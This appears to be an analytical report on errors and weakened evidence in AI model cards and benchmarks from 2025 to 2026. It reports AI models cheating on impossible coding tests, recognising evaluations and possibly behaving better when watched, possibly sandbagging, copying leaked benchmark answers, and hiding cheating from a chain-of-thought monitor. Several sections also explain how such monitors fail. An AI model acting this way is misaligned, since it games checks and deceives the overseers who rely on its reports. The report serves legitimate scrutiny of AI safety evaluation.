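To measure this, Anthropic gave its models coding tasks that it had made impossible, without telling them, by planting a bug in a test or leaving out a component the program needed. An automated classifier counted how often the models cheated, first with minimal instructions and then with instructions to write a general solution and report unreasonable tasks or incorrect tests. In one task, Anthropic planted a wrong answer in the fourth test of a program for calculating integrals. Claude Opus 4 added a special case to pass the test when given minimal instructions,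 but reported that the test was wrong when given the longer ones.

In the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic reported the wrong rates for the longer instructions:

| Cheating rate with the longer instructions | First published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 5% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 7% |

The correction reversed the order of the two models. A business that used the original card to choose a model for unsupervised coding would have thought that a short instruction almost stopped Opus 4 from cheating on impossible tasks, when the model still cheated on about one in five. Anthropic explained only that it had "found an error" in the original number for Opus 4. Readers can't tell from this whether the error affected other figures. A typo would leave the rest of the table unaffected, but a fault in the classifier could have distorted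 the other columns too.

Anthropic first published the correct figures on 5 August, in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, with a footnote on the change. It did not correct the original card until 2 September, so for four weeks anyone who read only that card saw the wrong figures. The addendum also referred readers to the uncorrected card for more detail on testing methods. When Anthropic corrected the card, it noted in the changelog that the addendum had already included the correct figures.

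Anthropic corrected the numbers in the original card but left the conclusion it had drawn from them. In the September copy, the caption under the corrected table still states that Opus 4 "performed best" with the longer instructions and may be more steerable than Sonnet 4, and that the instructions cut cheating by over nine times for Opus 4 and 4.5 times for Sonnet 4. Both models cheated 51% of the time with minimal instructions, so the corrected reductions are about 2.7 times for Opus 4 (51 / 19) and 7.3 times for Sonnet 4 (51 / 7). Anthropic had already written a new caption in the addendum, which stated that Sonnet 4 was less prone to reward hacking than Opus 4 in every category.

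The caption's broader claim still holds. Both models cheated far less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated 80% of the time even with the longer instructions. The error also does not appear to have affected Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which depended on whether the model could help with weapons.

A second error bore more directly on that decision. Companies that make custom DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and one of Anthropic's biological tests measures whether a model can get around this screening. In another footnote to the addendum, Anthropic disclosed that the Claude 4 card had shown incorrect scores for two of the test's five criteria, and it printed a corrected chart. On the corrected scores, neither Opus 4 nor Opus 4.1 came close to meeting those two criteria reliably, so the correction raised no new concern.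 However, it was not in the original card's changelog as of September 2025. Either Anthropic left the old chart in place, which would make the footnote a later caveat, or it replaced the chart without recording the change, which would be an unmarked edit.

### What Claude Opus 4.5 had trained on

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. A model sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The benchmark's developer, the ARC Prize Foundation, publishes some puzzles for training and others for testing, and keeps another set private. A test score is of little use if the model has seen the test puzzles before.

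In the first version of its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles. On 24 November 2025 it corrected this in the changelog. It had pooled the public training and test puzzles, reshuffled them and trained on a new split. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles with a chart of scores the Foundation measured on puzzles it had held back.

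The old chart was a poor measure of the model's ability, since Opus 4.5 had probably trained on some of the puzzles in it. The headline score of 80.0% came from puzzles that Anthropic had not trained the model on, and it did not change. That score may still partly reflect practice on a larger set of similar puzzles rather than general reasoning. Readers need the details in the changelog to consider this, because Anthropic now says in the body of the card only that it trained the model on "the public dataset".

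This correction concerned a claim about ability and had little or no effect on Anthropic's safety case. Leaked answers can even make a safety assessment more cautious, because they raise scores, and a developer arguing that a model is not dangerous needs low ones. They are more troubling in comparisons with competitors' models, where they make the developer's own model look better. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic warned that Opus 4.5's near-perfect results in a mathematics competition might be inflated because the training data included rephrased questions and official solutions.

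### How developers mark their changes

By the end of 2025, Anthropic had settled on putting a changelog near the front of the card and listing each change under its date, often with the old and new wording. This is the clearest system among the cases here, but Anthropic issues a revised card as a new file at a new address, so a reader with the older link sees an outdated changelog that looks complete. An older copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 card has a changelog that ends on 10 February 2026, while a copy at a different address has an added entry for 17 February. The Opus 4.1 addendum itself links to the Claude 4 card at two different addresses.

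OpenAI mostly uses addenda and short notes. It published the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026 and updated it the next day, adding a sentence to the introduction saying that the card now had more information about safeguards for developers who build on the model. The note gives the date and subject of the update but not the passages that changed, so a reader would have to compare the two versions to find them. Developers don't add a note for every edit, and some edits don't need one. For example, a change to the same card that ConductAtlas (2026) detected on 4 September 2026 affected only links to other OpenAI publications.

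OpenAI also restates old results in new cards. The GPT-5.5 card includes new scores for earlier models on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. OpenAI had found that answers could score higher just for being longer, so it now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, which lowers its score by about 13 points, while GPT-5's averaged 2,904, which lowers its score by about five.

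| HealthBench score | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 63.1 | 64.2 |
| After the adjustment | 57.7 | 50.9 |

The newer model goes from slightly ahead to well behind. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI disclosed the new method and warned that scores might differ from those in previous cards. This is good practice, but it doesn't help someone who looks up a HealthBench score in an older card.

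A changed score doesn't necessarily mean that the old one was wrong. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% of prohibited requests, and in August it reported 97.27%. It had updated the prompts in between and ran the later test only in English. Readers who compare the two cards without checking the method could mistake the lower figure for an unannounced correction or a decline in the model.

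Google, Meta and xAI also publish model cards, and comparing how they correct them would take a dated search of successive versions. A developer can only log corrections to results it has published, so a long changelog can be a sign of openness as much as of carelessness. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro mentioned many tests without giving the results. He found several cases of this in Anthropic's card as well.

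### What the changelogs contain

Most of what Anthropic logs has little to do with safety. The changelogs for Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 (up to 10 February 2026) and Opus 4.8 have 19 entries between them, which fall roughly into these groups:

| Kind of change | Entries |
|---|---|
| Typing errors, formatting and names | 8 |
| Capability scores and details of tests | 4 |
| Links added or text moved | 3 |
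| Safety results, practices or commitments | 3 |
| A new footnote that the changelog does not describe | 1 |

About 42% of the entries are typographical or nearly so, and three (about 16%) concern safety. One gives new figures for the impossible tasks, one covers a paragraph in the Opus 4.5 card affirming that Anthropic still did not train on the model's chain of thought, and one inserts "frontier" into the commitment in the Opus 4.6 card. Only the new figures changed a result that Anthropic had used to support a conclusion about a model's behaviour.

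These percentages depend on how one sorts 19 entries from a single company, and the entries vary in size. For example, Anthropic logged several formatting fixes to the Claude 4 card, including a changed semicolon, in one line. More importantly, the count includes only what Anthropic chose to log. The share of known errors that reach a changelog would be a better measure of candour, but nobody outside the company can calculate it. That share is below 100%, because the incorrect DNA screening scores did not reach a changelog.

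The proportions can also shift when a developer changes its safeguards after release. In a single revision of its 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic logged at least four changes to do with its safeguards on using the model to develop other advanced language models. It described a new safeguard that switches such requests to an Opus model, and it removed a footnote about how the model behaved under the previous version because this was "no longer relevant". The old text described safeguards that Anthropic had since replaced, and Anthropic had not found a mistake in it. But the footnote was relevant to anyone assessing the model as first released, who would now need an older copy of the card to read it.

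## Tests that stopped measuring what they were used for, late 2025 to mid-2026

Most of the corrections Anthropic logged in 2025 replaced a wrong number or word with the right one. This does not help when the number is accurate but the test no longer measures what the developer used it for. Between November 2025 and July 2026, developers reported two main causes of this problem. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in actual use. Or the test itself may be faulty, because it marks correct answers wrong or because its answers have leaked into the model's training data.

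A model that never blackmails anyone in a simulated office gets a perfect score whether it is trustworthy or only responding to signs that the office is fake.

### Suppressing the signs of recognition

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. Counting these remarks does not show whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic tried to find out for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and then for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, by weakening the suspicion inside the model and rerunning the behavioural tests.

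The method works on activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. Anthropic recorded Opus 4.5's activations after two nearly identical prompts. The first described the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation with a user, and the second described it as simply having a conversation. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first leaves a direction, or vector, that roughly represents "this is a test". During the behavioural tests, Anthropic then pushed the activations the other way:

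h′ = h − 0.25 × N × v

Here h is the activation at the model's middle layer, v is the vector scaled to length one, and N is the average size of the activations at that layer. Anthropic chose 0.25 because it was roughly the strongest push that did not garble the output. It built four vectors from contrasting prompts and took others from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features that people can label. Because any interference might make a model behave worse, Anthropic also pushed against random features as a control.

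In February 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with some changes. It used only the four contrastive vectors, applied them at every layer instead of one, and set the strength at 0.1 on a different scale. For controls, it used pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving.

| Test, with recognition suppressed | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
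|---|---|---|
| Automated audits, in which an AI investigator probes the model in simulated scenarios | Modest rise in misaligned behaviour; a weaker rise with random features | Moderate rise with one vector; much smaller changes with the others and the controls |
| Sabotaging research; framing someone for a crime | No change | Near zero throughout |
| Blackmail | Slight rise with some vectors, none with random features | Near zero throughout |
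| Helping to deceive a user | Worse with several vectors, but random features sometimes had as large an effect | Near zero throughout |
| Sycophancy | Worse with several vectors, but random features sometimes had as large an effect | Near zero throughout |
| Practical biology questions | No significant change | No significant change |

Anthropic plotted most of these effects without stating their size in the text. It concluded that recognition influenced behaviour noticeably less in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, but warned that the two experiments used different vectors and tests. In the controls, random interference also made Opus 4.5 behave somewhat worse, so part of the rise in the audits came simply from disturbing the model.

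The Opus 4.6 result is harder to dismiss. Only one of the four vectors had much effect on the audits, which could be chance, but that vector also substantially reduced the model's remarks about testing, as one would expect if it captured recognition of testing better than the others did. With this vector suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, though still less than Sonnet 4.5. The older models were tested without any such suppression, so the comparison does not show that Opus 4.6's underlying behavior is worse.

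### Two readings of the Opus 4.6 result

Anthropic offered two explanations for the rise. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to take part in harmful misuse in real conditions than the tests had suggested. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, the model would be just as wary of a real criminal, and the experiment disabled a defence it would normally have.

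The results somewhat favour the second explanation. Cooperation with users' misuse and with harmful instructions from developers increased most, and in both cases suspicion of the other party is useful. Self-preservation, power-seeking and unprompted deception rose less, though a model hiding bad goals would be expected to reveal these behaviours once it stopped suspecting a test. This evidence is indirect. A better check would be whether the same internal signal appears when real users attempt misuse. If it appears only in tests, the first explanation is more likely.

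The suppression of Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested was incomplete, so the near-zero blackmail rates do not show how it would behave if it believed the scenario was real. Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, to look for suspicion that Opus 4.6 had not stated. It sampled 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each blackmail transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the oracle's description of any of them mentioned a test. Unstated awareness was very common before suppression and remained fairly common afterwards, even though the model had almost stopped mentioning tests.

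That way of counting can also produce too high a figure. If the oracle wrongly mentions testing for 2% of tokens, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 tokens is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The fall after suppression is informative because the same error rate applies before and after, but the absolute level is hard to interpret without knowing how often the oracle is wrong.

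### What outside testers could conclude

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent three working days on an early version of Opus 4.6. It found no case in which the model sabotaged AI safety research. It also measured how often the models mentioned being tested and how well they could spot a test when asked, in findings that Anthropic published in the card:

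| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the evaluation from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three models at telling tests from real use (guessing would score 50%) and the least likely to bring up testing. A developer that tracked only how often the models brought it up would have seen an almost 80% improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while the underlying problem was getting worse. The Institute warned that its results might not reflect how the model would behave when it had a real opportunity for sabotage.

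Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other signs of misalignment, declined to give a verdict on Opus 4.6. It received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often included statements that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time. In a statement written with Anthropic, Apollo said that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

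This is an unusually clear limit on what a clean result can support. Anthropic could have truthfully reported only that Apollo found no egregious misalignment, and many readers would have taken that as an endorsement. The card was public by 6 February, less than two weeks after Apollo first had access. A developer that gives testers so little time can expect more inconclusive results as models get better at recognising tests.

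Apollo saw many more remarks about testing than the Institute did. The two organisations used different scenarios and may have had different versions of the model, so their figures need not conflict, but no single rate of evaluation awareness describes a model. Anthropic reported unstated suspicion of testing in roughly 29% of its test transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model it assessed later in 2026. That figure cannot be compared directly with the Institute's 2.3% for Opus 4.6, which covers remarks the model made openly.

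### Earlier conclusions about alignment

These findings raise a question about every model that developers had already judged with similar tests. Anthropic responded mainly by changing how it trained and tested its next model. It had seen the problem in Sonnet 4.5, whose stated awareness of being tested rose during training, and suppressing that awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed parts of the training that it suspected of making the problem worse, and never trained the model on scenarios resembling its "honeypot" tests, which offer a model a chance to do something seriously wrong.

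The change only partly worked. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 4.5, but by the end of training it did so about as often. Anthropic suspected that it had partly caused this by teaching the model to think carefully about the motives behind a prompt.

In the same card, Anthropic stopped relying on its blackmail, framing and research sabotage scenarios as its "primary source of evidence" about such behaviour because they produced so much evaluation awareness. This partly retracted a type of evidence, but Anthropic did not then reassess the models it had already tested with those scenarios. When it compared Opus 4.5 with older models in the automated audits, it showed the older models' original rates, with nothing suppressed.

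Anthropic had less to reassess for Sonnet 4.5, because it had reported the sharp rise in awareness in that model's own card. The case for leaving the results alone is weaker for earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.1, whose results Anthropic continued to use as a baseline. A full reassessment would mean repeating the suppression experiments on each old model, and Anthropic might reasonably spend that staff time on the models that most people now use. It could still have added a short note to the older cards saying that it had since given the tests a lesser role.

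The same question applies to OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models. Only a search of the companies' later cards and framework reports can settle whether they reopened any conclusion about alignment. OpenAI's best-documented withdrawals in this period concerned coding ability rather than alignment.

### Why the direction of an error matters

A model that recognises it is being tested can distort a test of ability as well as a test of behaviour. It may sandbag, or deliberately do badly, perhaps to avoid the extra safeguards that a high score would trigger. Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6, and staff reviewed the flagged transcripts and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic also looked for tasks on which later versions of the model did clearly worse than earlier ones, since this might mean that a tendency to sandbag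 had developed in training.

A check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, flagged eight of about 200 tasks. Three had low scores because later versions of the model refused more often, two were close to the maximum score and prone to cheating, and one involved a quirk in short contexts. The last two, both about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, had no clear explanation, although a brief investigation pointed to harmless variation. Anthropic acknowledged that sufficiently subtle sandbagging could easily escape the check.

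Whether such an error makes a safety claim weaker depends on which way it pushes the score:

| Fault | Measured ability | Finding that a model is below a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The model underperforms on purpose | Too low | Weaker |
| The test rejects correct answers | Too low | Weaker |
| Answers have leaked into the training data | Too high | Unharmed, or stronger |
| The test accepts incomplete answers | Too high | Unharmed, or stronger |

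Developers often use the same benchmark to advertise a model and to show that it is not dangerous. SWE-bench Verified had, or was at risk of, every fault in the table except deliberate underperformance.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes its own fix. It passes if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set as part of the company's safety work, because the ability to complete software tasks independently was a key component of its "Medium" risk level for autonomy.

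OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to repair an older benchmark that often rejected correct fixes. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reported that this review had missed many faults. The company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same.

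OpenAI had run its o3 model 64 times on each problem and picked out the 138 that it did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each of these, and another team checked every fault they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5% (about 49 problems), the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix.
- In 18.8% (about 26), the tests checked for something the description had not asked for.
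- In 5.1% (about 7), there was some other fault.

The total is about 82 problems (0.594 × 138), or 16.4% of the full set of 500. In one, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation. That name does not appear in the description, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but gave the function a different name would fail. In another, the description covers only one of the three related bugs that the tests check.

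The figure of 16.4% is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. Problems with tests that were too lenient would have been left out of the audit, because o3 would have passed them.

If all 82 faulty problems were impossible to pass, the highest achievable score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Opus 4.6 scored 80.84%, or about 404 problems, which is 97% of that maximum. The best published scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Some of this apparent slowdown in progress may have occurred because few fairly solvable problems were left.

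The maximum was not firm because of the second fault. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description left out. Information about the fix had apparently been in the model's training data.

To see how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced a fix or exact details of a problem in at least some cases. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one problem from its identification number alone. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed some in its questions, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for this. OpenAI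 published examples but no leakage rate for each model, so readers can't correct the scores for the effect.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark's page at a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, now labels it "Flawed".

### A threshold 1.26 problems away

Anthropic had used part of this benchmark to judge whether Opus 4.5 had reached a capability threshold, and used it again for Opus 4.6. It selected the 45 problems that would take an engineer more than an hour and set the cutoff at solving more than half of them (22.5), averaged over ten attempts. Opus 4.5 averaged 21 and Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24, so Anthropic reported both as just below the cutoff.

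Just a few broken tests would be enough to reverse that finding. If the 45 problems had the same share of faults as the whole set, about seven would be broken. The true number could be higher, because faulty problems are concentrated among those that models fail, or lower, because Anthropic described the 45 as "valid" and may have screened them. The table shows the scores after removing broken problems that the model failed, and then after also counting three of the remaining problems as failures, on the assumption that the model solved them from memory.

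| Assumption (illustrative) | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No faults, as reported | 46.7% | 47.2% |
| 3 broken problems | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 broken problems | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 7 broken problems | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| 7 broken problems, 3 others solved from memory | 47.4% | 48.0% |

Three broken problems would be enough to put Opus 4.6 over the threshold, and four would put Opus 4.5 over it. Three memorised answers would bring both back under it. Given OpenAI's audit, a margin of 1.26 problems is almost no evidence of which side of the threshold Opus 4.6 was on, though the audit does not show that either model crossed it.

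The practical consequences were small because crossing this line would have required no new safeguard. The line marked what Anthropic called a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic had already met the security standard that the checkpoint called for, and it released both models under AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that it no longer used automated tests to rule out the higher threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher.

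Even so, the benchmark was one of the few automated tests that the models had not yet beaten. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the others, and Anthropic said they no longer provided useful evidence that the model was below the higher threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, although five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible. Some of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of a different threshold or took a more pessimistic view on reflection.

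Asking people to clarify surprising answers is sensible, but Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the 11 whose answers supported its conclusion. Some of them might also have misread the question, and rechecking only the other answers could shift the count only toward that conclusion.

### Whether anyone revised the cards

The changelog in one copy of the Opus 4.6 card runs to 6 March 2026, 11 days after OpenAI's announcement, and has no entry about SWE-bench. That is too short a period to conclude that Anthropic stayed silent, since it may have added an entry later or addressed the matter elsewhere. Anthropic could not easily recalculate its result, because OpenAI's announcement names only a few of the 82 broken problems, but it could have added a one-line caveat without recalculating.

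A benchmark that understates coding ability would lower any rating that relied on it. OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 low for autonomy in February 2025, for example. In its announcement, OpenAI noted that tracking such abilities was an important part of its Preparedness Framework, but it did not revisit any earlier rating. Newer models had by then far outstripped GPT-4.5, which makes a reassessment less urgent but does not show how much the old rating depended on the test.

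Anthropic has been more explicit about faults in tests it built itself. One test asks a model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip. Earlier cards included two versions of this test that banned certain shortcuts. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 card that these versions were no longer reliable, because its prompts repeatedly urged the model to do better, which often led it to break the rules in ways the grader did not detect. The retraction appeared only in this newer card, but the fault had inflated the scores, so it did not undermine any earlier finding that a model was below a threshold.

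A developer can also change the threshold that scores are judged against. In one biological test, experts use a model to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders count critical failures out of 18. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. In the Opus 4.6 card, it lowered this threshold to 1.8, saying the stricter figure better reflected how hard it is to carry out a complex protocol in the physical world.

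The change in threshold did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. But users of Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, down from 8.4 with Opus 4, and another drop of the same size would have brought the average to 2.8, which crosses the old threshold but not the new one. These averages are not a clean trend, because the groups had different amounts of time, between two and four days. Anthropic disclosed both thresholds and its reason for the change, so readers can apply the old one themselves.

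### The retraction of the SWE-bench Pro recommendation

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, had launched that benchmark in September 2025, and the company's paper *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) described it as more realistic and "contamination-resistant". OpenAI had tested it for leaked answers and found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

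That check addressed only one of the two faults OpenAI had just found in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported no audit of whether the new benchmark's tests were fair until July 2026, less than five months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI wrote in it, "we retract our earlier recommendation".

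An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents that could run the code investigated each task, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review confirmed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. As in the older benchmark, some tests were too strict and some descriptions left out requirements. Other descriptions were misleading, and some tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

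The scores were a warning sign. The best result had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but no model could have scored much above 70% if 30% of the tasks had been impossible. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, and the agents counted only 531 sound ones. The top model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

Lax tests explain only some of these passes. The agents found lax tests in about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69. That leaves at least 26 tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', that the model passed despite unfair tests or poor descriptions. The model may have guessed the missing requirements, since unfair tests are not always impossible to pass, or it may have had access to the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis,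 a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

The errors in SWE-bench Pro can therefore raise or lower a model's score. An observer who doesn't know which tasks a model passed cannot assume that a low score overstates its safety or that a high score exaggerates its skill. OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations could end up "misrepresenting safety cases", but it did not name a safety case that had been misrepresented.

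The July announcement is otherwise an exemplary response to undercut evidence. OpenAI used the word "retract", named the recommendation it was withdrawing and published its reasons. It also had relatively little to lose, since it was withdrawing advice about another company's benchmark and did not have to admit that one of its own models was more dangerous than it had claimed.

### Rescoring BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam

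Anthropic's handling of two other benchmarks shows that a developer can make a precise correction when it knows which answers are at fault. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult academic questions. A model with web access can cheat on either by finding the test's answers online instead of working them out.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic improved the software it used to detect this and revised three scores in the Opus 4.6 card:

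| Benchmark | Before | After | Newly flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | 3 |
| BrowseComp, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 |
| BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 |

Anthropic marked the three answers wrong in the single-agent score without rerunning the questions. It tested the version in which several copies of the model work together again on all 11 questions, with the sources of the leaks blocked, and the model still got eight right. If the single agent had done as well on a rerun, it would have got about two of its three right, so the correction was probably a little harsh. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so lower scores in the same chart may still include a few improper answers.

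Anthropic linked the March entry to a post about evaluation awareness on BrowseComp. The two problems in this period overlap here, because a model that identifies which benchmark it is taking can also search for the answers.

Anthropic marked these corrections and gave a reason for them, making the last about a month after releasing the model. The changes were tiny, and none affected a safety decision. The copy of the card that records a BrowseComp revision of 0.24 percentage points still lists a SWE-bench result of 21.24 out of 45 against a threshold of 22.5, and it doesn't mention OpenAI's audit.

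## April and May 2026: reasoning text exposed to training rewards

A developer that no longer trusts a behavioural test can still read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers or acts. Models that are about to cheat often write that they are going to. But this text is good evidence only if training doesn't reward the model for making it look innocent. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that rewards its models access to their reasoning, and in May OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake. Neither company found that a model had learned to hide its intentions. Still, innocent-looking reasoning from the affected models was weaker evidence of good behaviour than it had seemed.

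### How a reward can teach concealment

Reinforcement learning makes whatever preceded a high reward more likely, including the reasoning. If the reward depends only on the result, such as whether a program passes its tests, how the reasoning reads doesn't directly affect the reward. Once the reward also depends on the reasoning, training directly favors reasoning that scores well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can solve a coding task honestly 40% of the time and can always pass by cheating. A pass earns 1 point. The developer then adds a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and deducts 1 point whenever it finds a plan to cheat.

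| Behaviour | Average reward for the result alone | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the penalty, open and concealed cheating earn the same reward, so the model has no incentive to conceal its cheating. The penalty discourages some cheating by making an honest attempt earn more than open cheating, but concealed cheating then earns the most.

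For *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025), OpenAI gave a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini partly written software and told it to make all the tests pass. GPT-4o checked the transcripts for cheating. It caught far more when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions, because the reasoning often included explicit plans to cheat, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

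OpenAI then lowered the model's reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. In one example from training without the penalty, the model wrote that it would add a function to skip every test, and did so. In an example from training with the penalty, it wrote "Nothing problematic here" and considered where the bug might be, then replaced the check inside a test with a statement that does nothing.

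A monitor that also read the code might have caught the disabled test, but OpenAI showed the monitor only the reasoning so it could study the effect in isolation. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought and treat even light pressure with "extreme caution", because it is hard to measure when a model starts hiding its intent.

In OpenAI's experiment, the monitor looked for plans to cheat, and the model lost reward whenever the monitor found one. In the accidents that came to light in 2026, the scoring systems had other purposes and happened to receive the model's reasoning. The reasoning might have had no effect on the scores, or reasoning that sounded careful might have scored higher. The experiment therefore shows how such an error could do harm, but not how much harm these errors did.

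### Claude Opus 4 and the pilot risk report

Anthropic had faced a question about its training on reasoning before the 2026 errors. On 26 October 2025 it finalised a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe by acting on bad goals. It commissioned an outside review as a trial of how it might account for arguments like the report's in future (Anthropic, 2025). It shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, whose *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is dated two days after the report.

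Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* states, citing the pilot report, that training had exposed Opus 4's reasoning to the oversight signal. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) Redwood, which researches how to keep AI systems under control, describes this as a miscommunication. Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid such training. Redwood credits METR and Anthropic with clearing the matter up.

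The episode had little bearing on whether Anthropic could release Opus 4. The company had concluded that the model was below the capability threshold that would have required such a report, and it described the pilot as "not currently load-bearing" under its scaling policy. But the episode matters to anyone who has checked Opus 4's reasoning for signs of bad intent. The copy of the Claude 4 card with Anthropic's September 2025 corrections is too early to show whether the company added this information.

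### The December assurance

On 5 December 2025, less than six weeks after finalising the pilot report, Anthropic added a paragraph about its training to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The changelog entry is broader than the paragraph it describes, and Anthropic worded the point differently again in its next two major documents.

| Date and document | What Anthropic wrote about training and reasoning text |
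|---|---|
| December 2025, Opus 4.5 changelog | It had continued its "practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". |
| December 2025, Opus 4.5 card | Reinforcement learning for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had no rewards or penalties based on reasoning text. Earlier training of Opus 4.5 had used older models' reasoning as examples. |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 card | It had "attempted to avoid any direct influences" on reasoning during reinforcement learning, but an error affected under 0.01% of episodes. |
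| April 2026, Mythos Preview risk update | It did not train against monitoring of reasoning, "with two exceptions", one of them an error that affected about 8% of episodes. |

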